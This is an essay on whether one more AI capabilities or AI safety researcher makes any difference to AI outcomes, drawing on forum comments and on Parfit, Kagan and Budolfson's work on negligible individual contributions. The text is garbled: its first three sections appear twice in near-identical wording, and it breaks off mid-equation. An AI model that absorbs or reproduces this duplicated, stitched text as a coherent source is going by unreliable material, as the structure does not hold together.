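# If one more AI capabilities researcher makes no difference, does one more safety researcher make none either?

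## The argument and the career choice behind it

A machine-learning researcher who worries about where AI is heading can often choose between capabilities research and safety research. Capabilities research is work that mainly makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner, for example through a better training method or a design that gets more out of the same hardware. Safety research is work that mainly lowers the chance that powerful AI causes a catastrophe. It includes alignment research, which tries to make systems do what people intend, as well as studying what goes on inside trained models and testing models for dangerous behaviour.

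The words "main effect" matter in both definitions because a single piece of work often improves both capabilities and safety. When researchers began training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, the models followed instructions better, which is an alignment result, and also became much better products.

Safety research and capabilities research affect the same outcome. Many people who worry about AI expect some company eventually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person at most intellectual work, and then to build more capable systems. They think whether that ends well depends on how well people understand how to control such systems by the time they exist. Safety research adds to that understanding, while capabilities research brings AGI sooner and leaves less time to gain it. Rob Bensinger set out this view in *Thoughts on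 AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022), based on notes by Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued that a person who publishes less capabilities work helps a little even if everyone else carries on.

People agonise over the choice. One researcher collected other people's views before accepting a job on the safety team of a frontier lab (a company that trains the most advanced models), and published them as *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*. The chance to see up close how companies build these systems was high on the list of reasons in favour. The career-advice article *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024) concludes that "it's complicated", since the answer depends on the role, the company and the individual. Its publishers had revised it after less than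 a year because events had made them more worried about such jobs.

Someone deciding whether to take a capabilities research job might argue that thousands of people already do this work, so one more changes nothing. This is the negligibility claim, that one person's contribution is too small to matter to whether AI goes well. The symmetry objection is that if one more capabilities researcher makes no difference, neither does one more safety researcher, so anyone who planned to do some good in safety loses their reason for it.

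### "About zero"

Both moves appear in the comments under Bensinger's post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. A commenter called 307th claimed that one more capabilities researcher makes a negligible difference. LessWrong collects 307th's side of the exchange on the page *All of 307th's Comments + Replies*.

307th was writing about people who come to AI because they worry about alignment, then avoid testing their own ideas in case one of them advances the field. One example was someone who wanted a PhD in machine learning but feared having to do capabilities research to get it. Another reader had suggested doing only unimportant capabilities research. 307th thought this was bad advice, because most new ideas fail and people learn the subject by finding out why. A student who holds back for years, 307th argued, understands less and also thinks AGI is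 nearer than it is, because they never saw their ideas fail.

According to 307th, the student gets nothing in return. The arrival date of AGI depends on DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI, Nvidia, universities all over the world, the Chinese government and others, as well as on progress in computing hardware. The date would move by "a small but real amount" if OpenAI dropped out, and by "about zero" if one bright PhD candidate did.

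Another commenter in 307th's thread accepted much of the practical advice but rejected the argument for it. The commenter agreed that the student could try out ideas and keep anything alarming private. But they wrote that most people's effect on anything significant is probably zero, "including solutions to alignment", because many people are at work and the problems are hard. They therefore thought it was a mistake to focus on the size of one person's effect in whole weeks or whole percentage points. However small the impact, "you can still choose exactly how small and what direction it is", so the commenter advised the student to compare the expected gains and harms of doing this PhD, a different PhD or none.

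The same commenter also believed that most machine-learning PhDs do little for capabilities because the next general-purpose model makes their work obsolete. Large models did this to years of work on tuning small language networks for particular tasks. Jay Bailey, also answering 307th, made a similar distinction. He defined capabilities work as advancing the state of the art, so his own six months of studying existing methods did not count. These are good reasons for a particular student to relax, but they concern what the student works on and would apply just as well if the student were the only person in the field.

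307th's own figures also conflict with a literal reading of "about zero". In the same discussion, 307th imagined a fifth of all capabilities researchers leaving for alignment and guessed that this would lengthen the time to AGI by 5 to 10 per cent. (The slowdown is smaller than the share who leave because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and hardware drives half of the progress.) If, for illustration, AGI is ten years away and a fifth of the field is 2,000 people, the delay is six to twelve months, or about two to four and a half hours per person who leaves. Each person's effect is too small to notice, but it is not zero, and the months of delay are the sum of these effects.

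307th's thought experiment was meant to show that an exodus of capabilities researchers who take the risk seriously would do harm, because the people left building AI would be the ones who don't. In later comments, 307th said that having people who care about the risk work on capabilities raises the odds of success "immensely". That may be right, but it is a claim about the whole group's benefits, while "about zero" is an estimate of the harm one person does. A PhD student who counts the harm of capabilities work one person at a time, and its benefits for everybody together, will always find that the benefits are greater.

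### "Selective fatalism"

Joe Rogero's *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, published in June 2025, by contrast advises against joining one. Several software engineers had asked him whether they should, and his answer is always no. He argues that the labs' main output is research that hastens superhuman machines, and that no lab is on track to align such machines. As a strong default, he considers signing up to help with that research "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". He also doesn't expect "the marginal extra researcher" who joins a lab to do safety research to improve the odds substantially.

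Those two judgements conflict, because one more capabilities researcher doesn't substantially worsen the odds either. If small effects don't matter, taking the capabilities job is not a grave mistake. If they do, the fact that one more safety researcher wouldn't substantially improve the odds is a poor reason to turn down the safety job.

A commenter under the post made this complaint, describing the problem as selectively applied fatalism about frontier labs. If the labs have even a 20 per cent chance of producing an aligned superintelligence, the commenter argued, a motivated person who joins could raise it. The commenter saw no reason the increase had to be substantial, since moving the odds from 20 per cent to 20.01 would be an incredible accomplishment for one person.

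Someone else then asked what the 0.01 would cost. Suppose that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would solve the problem with a probability of 80 per cent, and that the new recruit's work also speeds the lab up and so takes some of that time away. The recruit does net harm, on this reckoning, if the nonprofits' chances fall by 0.0025 percentage points or more. One way to get that figure is to treat the two efforts as independent and to assume that one success is enough:

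- The lab's extra 0.01 points matter only if the nonprofits fail, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The gain is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 points.
- The nonprofits' lost 0.0025 points matter only if the lab fails, which happens 80 per cent of the time. The loss is 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002 points.

Under these assumptions, a loss a quarter the size of the gain cancels it. The first commenter found such a loss unrealistic and added that the real dispute was over whether labs can solve alignment at all. I put more weight on the form of the exchange than on its numbers, which both sides made up.

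## The argument and the career choice behind it

A machine-learning researcher who worries about where artificial intelligence is heading can often choose between capabilities research and safety research. Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring powerful systems sooner, such as developing a better training method or a design that gets more out of the same hardware. Safety research is work whose main effect is to lower the chance that powerful AI causes a catastrophe. It includes alignment research (making systems do what people intend), studying what goes on inside trained models, and testing models for dangerous behaviour.

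The words "main effect" matter in both definitions because a single piece of work often has both effects. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers made the models follow instructions better, which is an alignment result, and also made them much better products.

Safety research and capabilities research affect the same outcome. Many people who worry about AI expect some company eventually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as able as a person at most intellectual work, and then to build more capable systems. They think a good outcome depends on how well people understand how to control such systems by the time they exist. Safety research adds to that understanding, while capabilities research leaves less time to develop it because it makes AGI arrive sooner. Rob Bensinger set out this view in *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities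 work* (2022), which he wrote from notes by Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Bensinger argued that a person who publishes less capabilities work helps a little even if everyone else carries on.

People find the choice hard. One researcher collected other people's views before accepting a job on the safety team of a frontier lab (a company that trains the most advanced models), and published them as *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*. One reason in favour was the chance to see up close how companies really build these systems. The career-advice article *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024) concludes that "it's complicated" because the answer depends on the role, the company and the individual. Its publishers had revised it after less than a year because events had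 made them more worried about such jobs.

One quick way to justify taking a capabilities job is to argue that thousands of people already do this research, so one more makes no difference. This argument relies on the negligibility claim, which is that one person's contribution is too small to affect whether AI goes well. The symmetry objection is that if this claim excuses one more capabilities researcher, it also implies that one more safety researcher makes no difference, so anyone who planned to do good by working on safety loses their reason to do it.

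### "About zero"

Both moves appear in the comments under Bensinger's post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. A commenter with the username 307th made the negligibility claim, and 307th's side of the exchange is on the LessWrong page *All of 307th's Comments + Replies*.

307th was writing about people who come to AI because they worry about alignment, then avoid testing their own ideas in case one of them advances the field. The example was someone who wanted a PhD in machine learning but feared having to do capabilities research to get it. Another reader had suggested doing only unimportant capabilities research. 307th thought this was bad advice, because most new ideas fail and people learn the subject by finding out why. A student who holds back for years ends up understanding less, and also thinks AGI is nearer than it is, because they never saw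 their own ideas fail.

According to 307th, the student gets nothing in return. The arrival date of AGI depends on DeepMind, Google Brain, OpenAI, Nvidia, universities all over the world, the Chinese government and others, as well as on progress in computing hardware. 307th estimates that the date would move by "a small but real amount" if OpenAI dropped out, and by "About zero" if one bright PhD candidate did.

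Another commenter in 307th's thread agreed that the student could try out ideas and put anything alarming in the filing cabinet, but rejected the argument for this advice. The commenter thought most people probably have no effect on anything significant, "including solutions to alignment", because many people are at work and the problems are hard. The student should therefore compare the expected gains and harms of doing this PhD, a different PhD or none, rather than ask whether one person's effect shows up in whole weeks or whole percentage points. However small the impact, the commenter wrote, "you can still choose exactly how small and what direction it is".

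The same commenter also believed that most machine-learning PhDs do little for capabilities because better general-purpose models make their work obsolete. Large models did this to years of work on tuning small language networks for particular tasks. Jay Bailey, also answering 307th, drew a similar boundary. He defined capabilities work as advancing the state of the art, so his own six months of studying existing methods did not count. These are good reasons for a particular student to relax, but they depend on what the student works on rather than on how many other people are in the field.

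307th's own figures are also hard to reconcile with "about zero" taken literally. In the same discussion, 307th guessed that if a fifth of all capabilities researchers left for alignment, progress towards AGI would slow by 5 to 10 per cent. The slowdown is smaller than the share of researchers leaving because extra researchers bring diminishing returns and because hardware drives half of the progress. If we assume for illustration that AGI is ten years off and that a fifth of the field is 2,000 people, the delay is six to twelve months, or roughly two to four and a half hours per person who leaves. Nobody would notice a delay of two hours, but 2,000 of them add up to about six months.

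307th would probably not have minded, since the thought experiment was meant to show that the exodus would do harm on balance by leaving AI to people who don't take the risk seriously. In later comments 307th went further and called capabilities work a reasonable alignment plan that raises the odds of success "immensely", because it matters whether the people building AI care about the risk. That may be right, but it is a claim about a whole group, while "about zero" is a claim about one person. A student who counts the harm of capabilities work for one person and its benefits for the whole group will nearly always conclude that the benefits are larger.

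### "Selective fatalism"

In June 2025 Joe Rogero published *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, which leans the other way. Several software engineers had asked him whether they should work at one, and he always says no. He argues that the labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines, and that no lab is on track to solve the hard problems of aligning them. He considers helping with that research, as a strong default, "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". He also doesn't expect "the marginal extra researcher" who joins a lab to work on safety to improve the odds substantially.

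If one more safety researcher doesn't substantially improve the odds, one more capabilities researcher presumably doesn't substantially worsen them either. If effects this small can be ignored, it is hard to see why taking the capabilities job is a grave mistake. If they can't be ignored, having only a small effect is a poor reason to turn down the safety job.

A commenter under the post made a similar complaint, objecting to what they called selectively applied fatalism about frontier labs. If the labs have even a 20 per cent chance of creating an aligned superintelligence, the commenter argued, a motivated person who joins could raise it. The commenter saw no reason the increase had to be substantial, since moving the odds from 20 per cent to 20.01 would be an incredible accomplishment for one person.

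Someone else then asked what the 0.01 would cost. Suppose that nonprofit researchers, given enough time, would solve the problem with a probability of 80 per cent, and that the new recruit's work also speeds the lab up and so takes some of that time away. The recruit does net harm, on this reckoning, if the nonprofits' chances fall by at least 0.0025 percentage points. One way to arrive at that figure is to treat the two efforts as independent and to assume that one success is enough:

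- The lab's extra 0.01 points matter only if the nonprofits fail, which happens 20 per cent of the time. The gain is 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 points.
- The nonprofits' lost 0.0025 points matter only if the lab fails, which happens 80 per cent of the time. The loss is 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.002 points.

A loss a quarter the size of the gain is enough to cancel it. The first commenter thought such a loss was unrealistic, and added that the real dispute was over whether labs can solve alignment at all. Both sides made their numbers up, but both thought a hundredth of a percentage point was worth arguing about.

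The charge of selective fatalism is only partly right. Most of Rogero's reasons for expecting little from safety researchers inside a lab concern the lab. He argues that commercial pressure steers their research towards the next product, that the company uses whatever it can of their findings to make its models stronger, and that newcomers lack the seniority to slow anything down. He also sends his readers to policy groups and independent safety organisations, which would be odd advice from someone who thought that one more safety researcher never matters. The charge is fair against his sentence about the marginal researcher, because taken alone it relies only on how little one person contributes, and that reasoning applies to safety researchers as much as to capabilities researchers.

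307th and Rogero thus make opposite exceptions. 307th treats the harm done by a single capabilities researcher as negligible but gives great weight to the good that risk-conscious researchers do inside the field. Rogero counts the harm in full but treats the good that a safety researcher might do in the same workplace as negligible.

### The argument in three steps

Leave out the particular people and the argument is short:

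(1) One more capabilities researcher cannot turn success into failure.

(2) One more safety researcher is like one more capabilities researcher in whatever makes (1) true.

(3) So one more safety researcher cannot turn failure into success.

Premise (2) requires less than it seems to. The two jobs can differ in pay, prestige and many other ways, as long as the reason for believing (1) applies to both. People who offer the excuse rarely say what that reason is. They may think the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it would come about even with somewhat more or less of what produced it. In that case (2) seems safe, since if one extra person on one side cannot change the outcome, one extra person on the other side probably cannot either. If they think one person is too small a part of such a large field to matter, (2) holds only if the safety field is large as well. If they think somebody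 else would have taken the job, (2) holds only if safety jobs fill as easily.

The argument can run in either direction. Someone who is sure of (1) and (2) can conclude (3) and dismiss both contributions. Someone who is sure that safety researchers matter can deny (3), keep (2), and conclude that (1) is false, so both contributions deserve to be taken seriously. The commenter who answered 307th argued in the second way. The argument is a problem for someone who takes a capabilities job because of (1) and plans to move into safety later to make a difference. They have to explain why (2) is false. The symmetry objection gives a fatalist who expects nothing from either job no reason to change course.

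Someone can take both contributions seriously and still judge one larger than the other, or accept some capabilities jobs. Steven Byrnes made this point in another discussion to 307th, who had urged people to stop worrying altogether about speeding up AI. Byrnes replied that if a decision brings AGI forward infinitesimally in exchange for a much larger benefit, that is worth knowing. A decision can also speed up AGI massively for an infinitesimal benefit, and people can't tell which case they are in if they decide beforehand not to consider the speed-up.

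### Three things "no difference" can mean

A contribution is pivotal if the outcome would have been different without it. On one reading, a researcher "makes no difference" if they are never pivotal. The word "cannot" in (1) and (3) suggests this reading, which is a very strong claim.

Suppose, as a toy case, that AI goes well if safety knowledge has reached 100 units when AGI arrives. One more capabilities researcher removes one unit by bringing the date forward, and one more safety researcher adds one. If the world would otherwise arrive with exactly 100 units, only the capabilities researcher would change the outcome. At 99, only the safety researcher would, and at 60 or 140, neither would. Since the two never both change the outcome in the same world, the likeness in (2) has to concern what people know beforehand, when nobody can say whether the figure will be 60, 99, 100 or 140, rather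 than how things actually turn out.

Another reading is that "no difference" means no expected effect. The expected effect of a contribution is the change it makes to the probability of a good outcome, given what is known beforehand. Raising that probability from 20 per cent to 20.01 per cent amounts to a one in ten thousand chance of turning a bad outcome into a good one. Someone could accept that figure and still be 99.99 per cent sure of changing nothing. The commenter who answered 307th wrote that most people's expected effect is "probably going to be zero", but must have meant the first reading, because the rest of the comment compares expected gains, which would be pointless if they were all zero.

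"No difference" can also mean that the contribution gives no moral reason for or against taking the job. The job-seeker needs this reading, and neither of the others implies it without further argument. A person might have no expected effect and still do wrong by joining in. Someone might also accept that the expected effect is real but tiny and think that salary, family or curiosity easily outweighs it, but then there is still a moral reason, even if it is outweighed.

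Much of the excuse's appeal comes from switching between these readings. The existence of thousands of other researchers supports "almost certainly not pivotal", but the excuse concludes that there is "nothing wrong with taking the job". An honest version has to keep the same reading from (1) through (3), and where it can fail depends on which reading it uses.

If the claim is about expected effect, (1) fails unless being unlikely to decide the outcome is the same as leaving its probability unchanged. Premise (2) can fail in more ways. The two kinds of work may not have equal effects on the same risk curve, which relates the balance of safety and capabilities effort to the probability of a good outcome. One field may be so much smaller than the other that a newcomer adds more to it. Extra safety researchers may be unable to make up for lost time, and a capabilities researcher who stays away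 may just be replaced by the next applicant. Even if the two expected effects were exactly equal, (2) could still be false as a claim about moral reasons, because doing a small harm may be worse than passing up a small good.

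## Unlikely to be decisive is not the same as having no effect

According to premise (1), one more capabilities researcher cannot turn success into failure. People who use the excuse usually mean only that this is very unlikely, but they then reason as if they had shown it to be impossible.

The expected effect of a person's work is the chance that it turns failure into success minus the chance that it turns success into failure. This is zero only if the work has no chance of changing the outcome or if the two chances happen to be equal. So if the work almost certainly won't change the outcome, that is a reason to think its expected effect is small, but not that it is zero.

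Suppose success takes a certain number of units of safety work, where a unit is what one researcher gets done in a career. Nobody knows the number, and it is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. If other people will do 600 units, a newcomer who adds one more faces these possibilities:

- Success takes 600 units or fewer (600 chances in 1,000). The world succeeds without the newcomer.
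- Success takes 602 units or more (399 chances in 1,000). The world fails even with the newcomer.
- Success takes exactly 601 units (1 chance in 1,000). The newcomer's work is pivotal.

The newcomer can be 99.9 per cent sure of not changing the outcome, yet their work raises the probability of success from 60 per cent to 60.1. The increase would be the same if other people were going to do 37 units of work or 950. The 60 per cent is the sum of 600 contributions of 0.1 points each, so rounding each contribution down to zero would make the total zero too. A capabilities researcher whose work leaves time for one less unit of safety research lowers the probability by the same 0.1 points.

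### Parfit's mistakes in moral mathematics

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known treatment of this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" argues against the claim that one person's contribution makes no difference when very many people are involved.

One of the mistakes is to divide a group's achievement by the number of people in it. Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft, whom four people can lift out by standing on a platform. If a fifth person joins, each can claim a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives, which sounds better than saving ten people alone elsewhere. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so the fifth person saves no one by joining, and the ten die. Dividing the credit can also undervalue a rescuer. If only four people are available and one of them could save fifty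 people elsewhere, each rescuer's share at the mine is 25 lives, so leaving looks better, but then the hundred miners drown. Each rescuer should instead compare how many people will live if they join the rescue with how many will live if they don't. For the same reason, dividing the achievements of AI safety by the number of safety researchers doesn't measure what one of them adds.

Another mistake is to ignore very small chances. Parfit argues that they matter when the stakes are very high or when people take the chance very many times. He grants that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but a nuclear engineer who ignored a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people would be making a serious error. If each of the many components in many reactors had that chance of failing catastrophically on any given day, a catastrophe would come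 fairly soon. AI research meets both of Parfit's conditions if a catastrophe could kill most people and thousands of researchers are making the same choice.

His worked example is a US presidential election between two candidates, Superior and Inferior. On the estimate he uses, a voter in a large state that could go either way has about one chance in a hundred million of deciding the result. He puts the population at two hundred million. The expected benefit of a vote for Superior is then

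(average benefit per American × 200 million) ÷ 100 million,

or twice the average benefit per American. Voting is worth the trouble, for someone who cares about everyone equally, if Superior's victory would benefit the average American by more than half of what it costs to go and vote. The chance is tiny, but the number of people affected cancels it out.

Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, had already used the example against two essays that advised utilitarians to ignore very tiny chances. He pointed out that utilitarians who followed this advice would have no reason to vote or to support a revolutionary movement. Ignoring such chances still has a place in decision theory. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls it "discounting" and notes that it solves many stubborn problems. For instance, a moral theory that absolutely forbids some act can give little guidance about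 risky choices unless people may ignore a small enough chance of committing it. But discounting can't excuse only the capabilities job, because if a one-in-100,000 chance of ruining the outcome is too small to count, so is an equal chance of saving it.

An effect can also be certain but very small. In Parfit's example, a thousand people each have a pint of water, and a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert. Each person can pour their pint into a cart, and the men will share the water equally. One pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody should pour. 307th's figures imply that each departing researcher would delay the date by a few hours, which looks more like Parfit's case than like a small chance of a large effect.

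Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers of people, but called his main arguments for this highly questionable. Parfit had also listed it as a mistake to look only at the effects of single acts, because two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment both act wrongly even if either shot alone would have killed. He later changed his mind about this. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together. This change concerns moral reasons that don't depend on a person's own expected effect, and his argument about small chances doesn't rely on such reasons.

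### Twenty-five chickens to a crate

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, asks whether buying a chicken from a factory farm does any harm. Suppose a butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Then the first 24 buyers seem to change nothing, and the 25th triggers an order that causes 25 more chickens to suffer. A shopper who can't tell which buyer they are has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken. Kagan argues that the size of the crate doesn't matter. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, a shopper has a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

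Kagan then points out that if exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, all of them make a difference, not just the last. Had any one of them stayed at home, the butcher would not have ordered another crate. If 67 people buy one, nobody makes a difference, including the person who bought the fiftieth, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates. A buyer makes a difference only if the day's total is a multiple of 25.

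The same correction applies to units of safety work. If success takes 601 units and researchers do exactly 601, every one of them is pivotal, because the world would have failed without their contribution. If they do 640, none is, not even the person who finished the 601st unit. So the outcome doesn't depend on a single hero or culprit.

Some effects don't seem to involve thresholds. In another of Kagan's cases, adapted from Parfit, a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine, and the victim supposedly can't feel the difference any single switch makes. Kagan denies that such a machine is possible. The victim says he is in no pain when all the switches are off and in agony when they are all on. His answer must change somewhere in between, so at least one switch makes a difference he can feel. Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, reaches a similar conclusion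 without assuming that the victim can detect the change. If each setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first.

The same reasoning applies to hours of delay. Suppose ten more years before AGI would improve the odds. Ten years contain about 44,000 two-hour periods. If none of them changed the odds when added to the ones before it, all 44,000 together could not change the odds.

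### Slack

Mark Budolfson argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) that Kagan's calculation fails in most real cases. In his counterexample, a man called Richard prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts in his basement at the start of each month and sells any left over to a neighbour, who burns them for heat. For years, customers have bought between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If they ever buy more than 18,000, Richard will print 25,000 the next month.

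Passing the threshold of 18,000 sales in a month would lead to 5,000 more T-shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, a buyer would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering them, for an expected effect of one T-shirt. But a buyer who has seen Richard's sales record knows that this month's total will almost certainly be nowhere near 18,000. If sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000, with two months in three falling within 500 of that, the buyer's chance of triggering the extra T-shirts is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect is less than a ten-millionth of a T-shirt.

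Budolfson concludes that people can't calculate their chance of being pivotal just by dividing one by the number of contributors, or by the size of the jump. They have to consider how far the likely total is from the nearest threshold. He uses "slack" to mean whatever keeps the total away from the threshold. Supermarkets and wholesalers throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and many ranchers respond to a bad year by feeding their cattle less rather than keeping fewer. With some slack at every stage, he argues, the chance that one shopper's choice affects the farm becomes "nearly infinitesimal".

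He compares this with an election in which voters know that one candidate is well ahead. A small model shows how fast the chance of casting the deciding vote can collapse. Let a million other people vote independently, each with the same probability of choosing Superior. One more vote for Superior decides the election only if the others tie. The chance of a tie depends on what the voter knows about that probability:

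| What the voter knows about each person's probability of choosing Superior | Chance of a tie |
|---|---|
| Exactly 50 per cent | 1 in 1,250 |
| Exactly 51 per cent | 1 in 10^90 |
| Somewhere from 49 to 53 per cent, all equally likely | 1 in 40,000 |
| Somewhere from 55 to 65 per cent, all equally likely | Effectively none |

A known lead of 51 to 49 makes a tie less likely than picking one particular atom at random from the observable universe. If a voter knows only that Superior's share will be between 49 and 53 per cent, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 40,000. Superior's total could then be anything from about 490,000 to 530,000, and only one of those roughly 40,000 totals is a tie. Every row has a million other voters, so the differences come entirely from how close the race is and how precisely the voter knows it.

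Kagan had allowed for this. He imagines a shopper who learns from a reliable phone call that 66 other people will buy a chicken today and that the butcher orders more whenever sales reach a multiple of 25. The expected effect of buying the 67th chicken is then zero, and Kagan accepts that his argument no longer shows that buying it is wrong. He and Budolfson agree that knowledge can remove the expected effect, but they disagree about whether ordinary shoppers have that knowledge.

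### How much do shoppers know?

Hedden argues that slack moves thresholds further apart rather than removing them. That makes one purchase less likely to cross a threshold, but usually makes the jump larger when one does. To be sure of having almost no effect, a shopper would have to know where the thresholds are and how many chickens other people will buy, and Hedden says shoppers know very little about either. In the T-shirt story, we are told both facts. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could say roughly where the thresholds are in the world chicken market. He thinks voting is different because everyone knows the rule for winning and polls show how close the race is.

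The economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman make the same point in *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018). They write that a shopper who knows that shops waste food or hold some in reserve still can't tell whether a threshold is near.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, offer the most developed reply. They concede to Budolfson that one can't just assume a chance of 1 in T, and they start from large groups instead. Economists' estimates imply that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more, because higher prices would put off some other buyers. The million purchases therefore add an average of 0.76 chickens each. For one shopper's effect to be negligible, that shopper's purchase would have to be unusual. An employee who knows a shop's ordering policy might have reason to think a purchase there is unusual,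 but most people have no such reason.

Their second argument allows production to respond to sales in jumps of any size, however irregular. Suppose a shopper's beliefs about the year's total follow a bell curve centred on 9.6 billion chickens, and the shopper is 95 per cent confident that the total will be within 20 million of that. Most people could not claim to be that precise. The shopper still cannot tell where the total will fall among the jumps, and Isaacs and colleagues calculate an expected effect of at least 0.68 chickens per purchase.

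They also consider signals that get lost on the way. Suppose shops send their orders to the wholesaler by carrier pigeon, and one bird in ten arrives. The wholesaler then passes the orders to the farm by skywriting, which also works one time in ten. Only 1 per cent of orders get through, so the expected effect of one purchase falls to a hundredth of what it was, and so does the effect of a million. Large numbers of purchases do make a large difference, so the chance that any one purchase gets through can't be close to zero.

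A single person's choice may have a larger expected effect than you would think, even after a long period of stability. Isaacs and colleagues examine the philosopher Andrew Chignell's imaginary chain of chicken restaurants, which hasn't changed its monthly order in ten years because demand has always stayed between two thresholds. They still calculate an expected effect of more than 0.08 chickens for each chicken's worth of sandwiches.

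The debate isn't over, and *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* concludes that the attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. But the disagreement is about how meat markets work and what shoppers can know about them. Even if Budolfson's objection succeeds, it rests on evidence about slack in particular supply chains, which nobody can get by counting shoppers.

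### Slack in AI research

The chicken case differs from the AI case in a way that helps Budolfson. Mösenbacher's *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?* ("Can consequentialists cope with overdetermination?") distinguishes periodic thresholds from singular ones. The butcher's threshold recurs every 25 sales, so no shopper is ever far from the next one. Whether AI goes well may be settled only once, and researchers could be very far from that one threshold.

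There is also no measured equivalent of the 760,000 chickens, since nobody has watched the world develop AI twice with different numbers of researchers. People who believe that large groups matter can still use the averaging argument. If a thousand more safety researchers would raise the probability of a good outcome by five percentage points, each would add an average of 0.005 points, or one chance in 20,000. Someone who accepts that estimate but denies that a particular newcomer would add about that much needs a reason why that newcomer differs from the average.

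In AI capabilities research, slack would mean that a good new idea doesn't change the date AGI arrives. A company might already have more ideas than it has computing power to test, or several teams might be about to find the same trick. In safety research, slack could mean a result that no company ever uses, or a method for controlling a kind of system that nobody ends up building.

There can also be slack in the outcome. Safety knowledge may end up so far beyond what is needed, or so far short of it, that a bit more or less would change nothing, in which case neither job makes a difference. Slack can excuse capabilities work while leaving safety work worthwhile only if it comes earlier, between the researcher's own work and the arrival date.

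307th's remark that hardware drives half of the progress in AI doesn't show that one researcher has no effect, because a bottleneck that halves the effect of one researcher also halves the effect of 2,000. 307th had already allowed for hardware in the guess that works out at a few hours of delay per person. That delay would be zero only if hardware alone set the date, but then a fifth of the field could leave without causing any delay, which 307th didn't believe.

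The commenter who thought that new general-purpose models make most machine-learning PhDs obsolete had a better case for slack on the capabilities side, but it covers only some topics, and safety techniques designed for today's models can become obsolete in the same way. Other arguments in these exchanges suggest that the slack is on the safety side. 307th expected people who moved into alignment early to "spin their wheels" because they wouldn't know what future systems would look like. Rogero thinks that commercial pressure diverts safety research inside the labs. If they are right, more safety work than capabilities work is wasted, which makes it harder to make up for a capabilities job by doing safety work later. None of these arguments is a reason to expect slack in capabilities research but not in safety research.

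### What it would take to know

Suppose instead that someone relies on slack in the outcome, and is willing to write off both jobs. How sure would they have to be? Go back to the units of safety work, and suppose again that other people will do 600. This time, let the best guess be that success takes 1,000, so the world will probably fail. If beliefs about the requirement follow a bell curve, the chance that one more unit is pivotal depends on how wide the curve is:

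| Range that contains the requirement with a probability of about two-thirds | Chance that one more unit is pivotal |
|---|---|
| 700 to 1,300 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 850 to 1,150 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 900 to 1,100 | 1 in 700,000 |
| 950 to 1,050 | 1 in 8 quadrillion |

In the bottom row, the negligibility claim is true for all practical purposes. But to be in that row, a person would have to know to within about 5 per cent how much research it takes to control machines that don't exist yet, and have a good estimate of how much research people will do. There is no equivalent of an opinion poll for either quantity. 307th thinks alignment will be "very doable" if the field takes it seriously in the last few years before AGI, while Rogero thinks that no lab is on track. 307th could be confident that alignment will succeed with or without one more researcher, and Rogero that it will fail either way, but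 each would have some reason to wonder whether the other is right.

Suppose a pessimist is 99 per cent sure that the world will fail whatever one researcher does. If they spread the remaining 1 per cent evenly over every requirement from 1 to 1,000 units, one more unit still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being pivotal. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that chance is worth 80,000 lives in expectation. The pessimist may reasonably think that other ways of spending a career would do more good, but they would have to be far more than 99 per cent sure of failure to make that figure negligible.

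The negligibility claim still holds where there is evidence that the outcome is overdetermined, such as a proof that no method could control these systems or a demonstration that ordinary methods work with a wide safety margin. The number of other people in the field is not evidence of this. In one of Parfit's rescue cases, five people stand on a platform that needs only four. Even though the group is small, none of the five individually makes a difference, because the other four are enough.

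## When both kinds of work push on the same risk curve

If the outcome itself has slack, so that a little more of either kind of work doesn't change it, then neither one more capabilities researcher nor one more safety researcher makes a difference. A small model shows why this slack can't make the capabilities job harmless without also making the safety job useless, and what could still make their effects unequal.

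Let S be the number of full-time safety researchers in the world and C the number of capabilities researchers. Write the balance between them as

x = a ln S − b ln C,

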